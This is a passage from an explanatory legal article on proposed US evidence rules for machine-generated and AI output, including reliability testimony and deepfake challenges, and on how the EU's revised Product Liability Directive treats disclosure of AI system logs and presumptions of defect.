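On May 7, 2026, the committee discussed a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, which is the question that mattered for the Cruise car's collision detector.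 They should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the training and present studies showing a low error rate. This approach is sensible for learned classifiers if the studies match the conditions of the case.

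The draft would probably cover some of the records discussed in earlier sections but not others. It would probably not cover a web server's entry for a request, because a witness would not need to be an expert to report that entry. It might well cover the Cruise software's conclusion "side impact" if a party offered that conclusion to prove how the crash happened. It might well also cover an AI model's report on what 1,300 transcripts contain. The transcripts are harder to classify, because they mix tool calls with text that the model wrote.

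The committee decided not to publish the revised draft and to consult technical experts first. Its report went to the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees, for a meeting on June 3–4. At the experts' meeting in Boston on October 15, panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft's definition does little to separate them, because it covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings to meet goals people have set, which arguably includes a plant controller that shuts a valve at high pressure.

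Overley (2026) reported on November 3 in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. If they shelve it, judges will keep applying the existing rules, which let them exclude unreliable output but do not clearly require the party offering it to prove reliability first.

The experts also discussed a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or other content made with generative AI. Anyone who claims an item is fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it could apply to an invented log. But the first step may be difficult for someone with only a printout, because a well-made fake log shows no visible signs of tampering. Earlier in 2026, only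 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported dealing with a deepfake challenge, so the committee has few cases to learn from.

### When a missing log counts against its owner

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of the risk to the company that holds the records. It will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but two articles make this easier.

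Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is a log with several million lines.

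Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

According to the directive's recitals, the second case includes a product that lacks a logging function required by law. A high-risk AI system that lacks the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore count as defective even if no one shows what it did wrong. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

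A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This could help somebody injured by an AI system whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. The company can rebut all these presumptions, and a complete log supported by an independent record would be a good way to do so.

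The first presumption would give a company more reason to search its servers carefully than the order in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which made Tesla pay certain costs but did not presume a defect. However, the company has to disclose only evidence it still has, and the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs on schedule after seven months may have nothing left to disclose when the claimant sues, and the court probably could not presume a defect for that reason alone.
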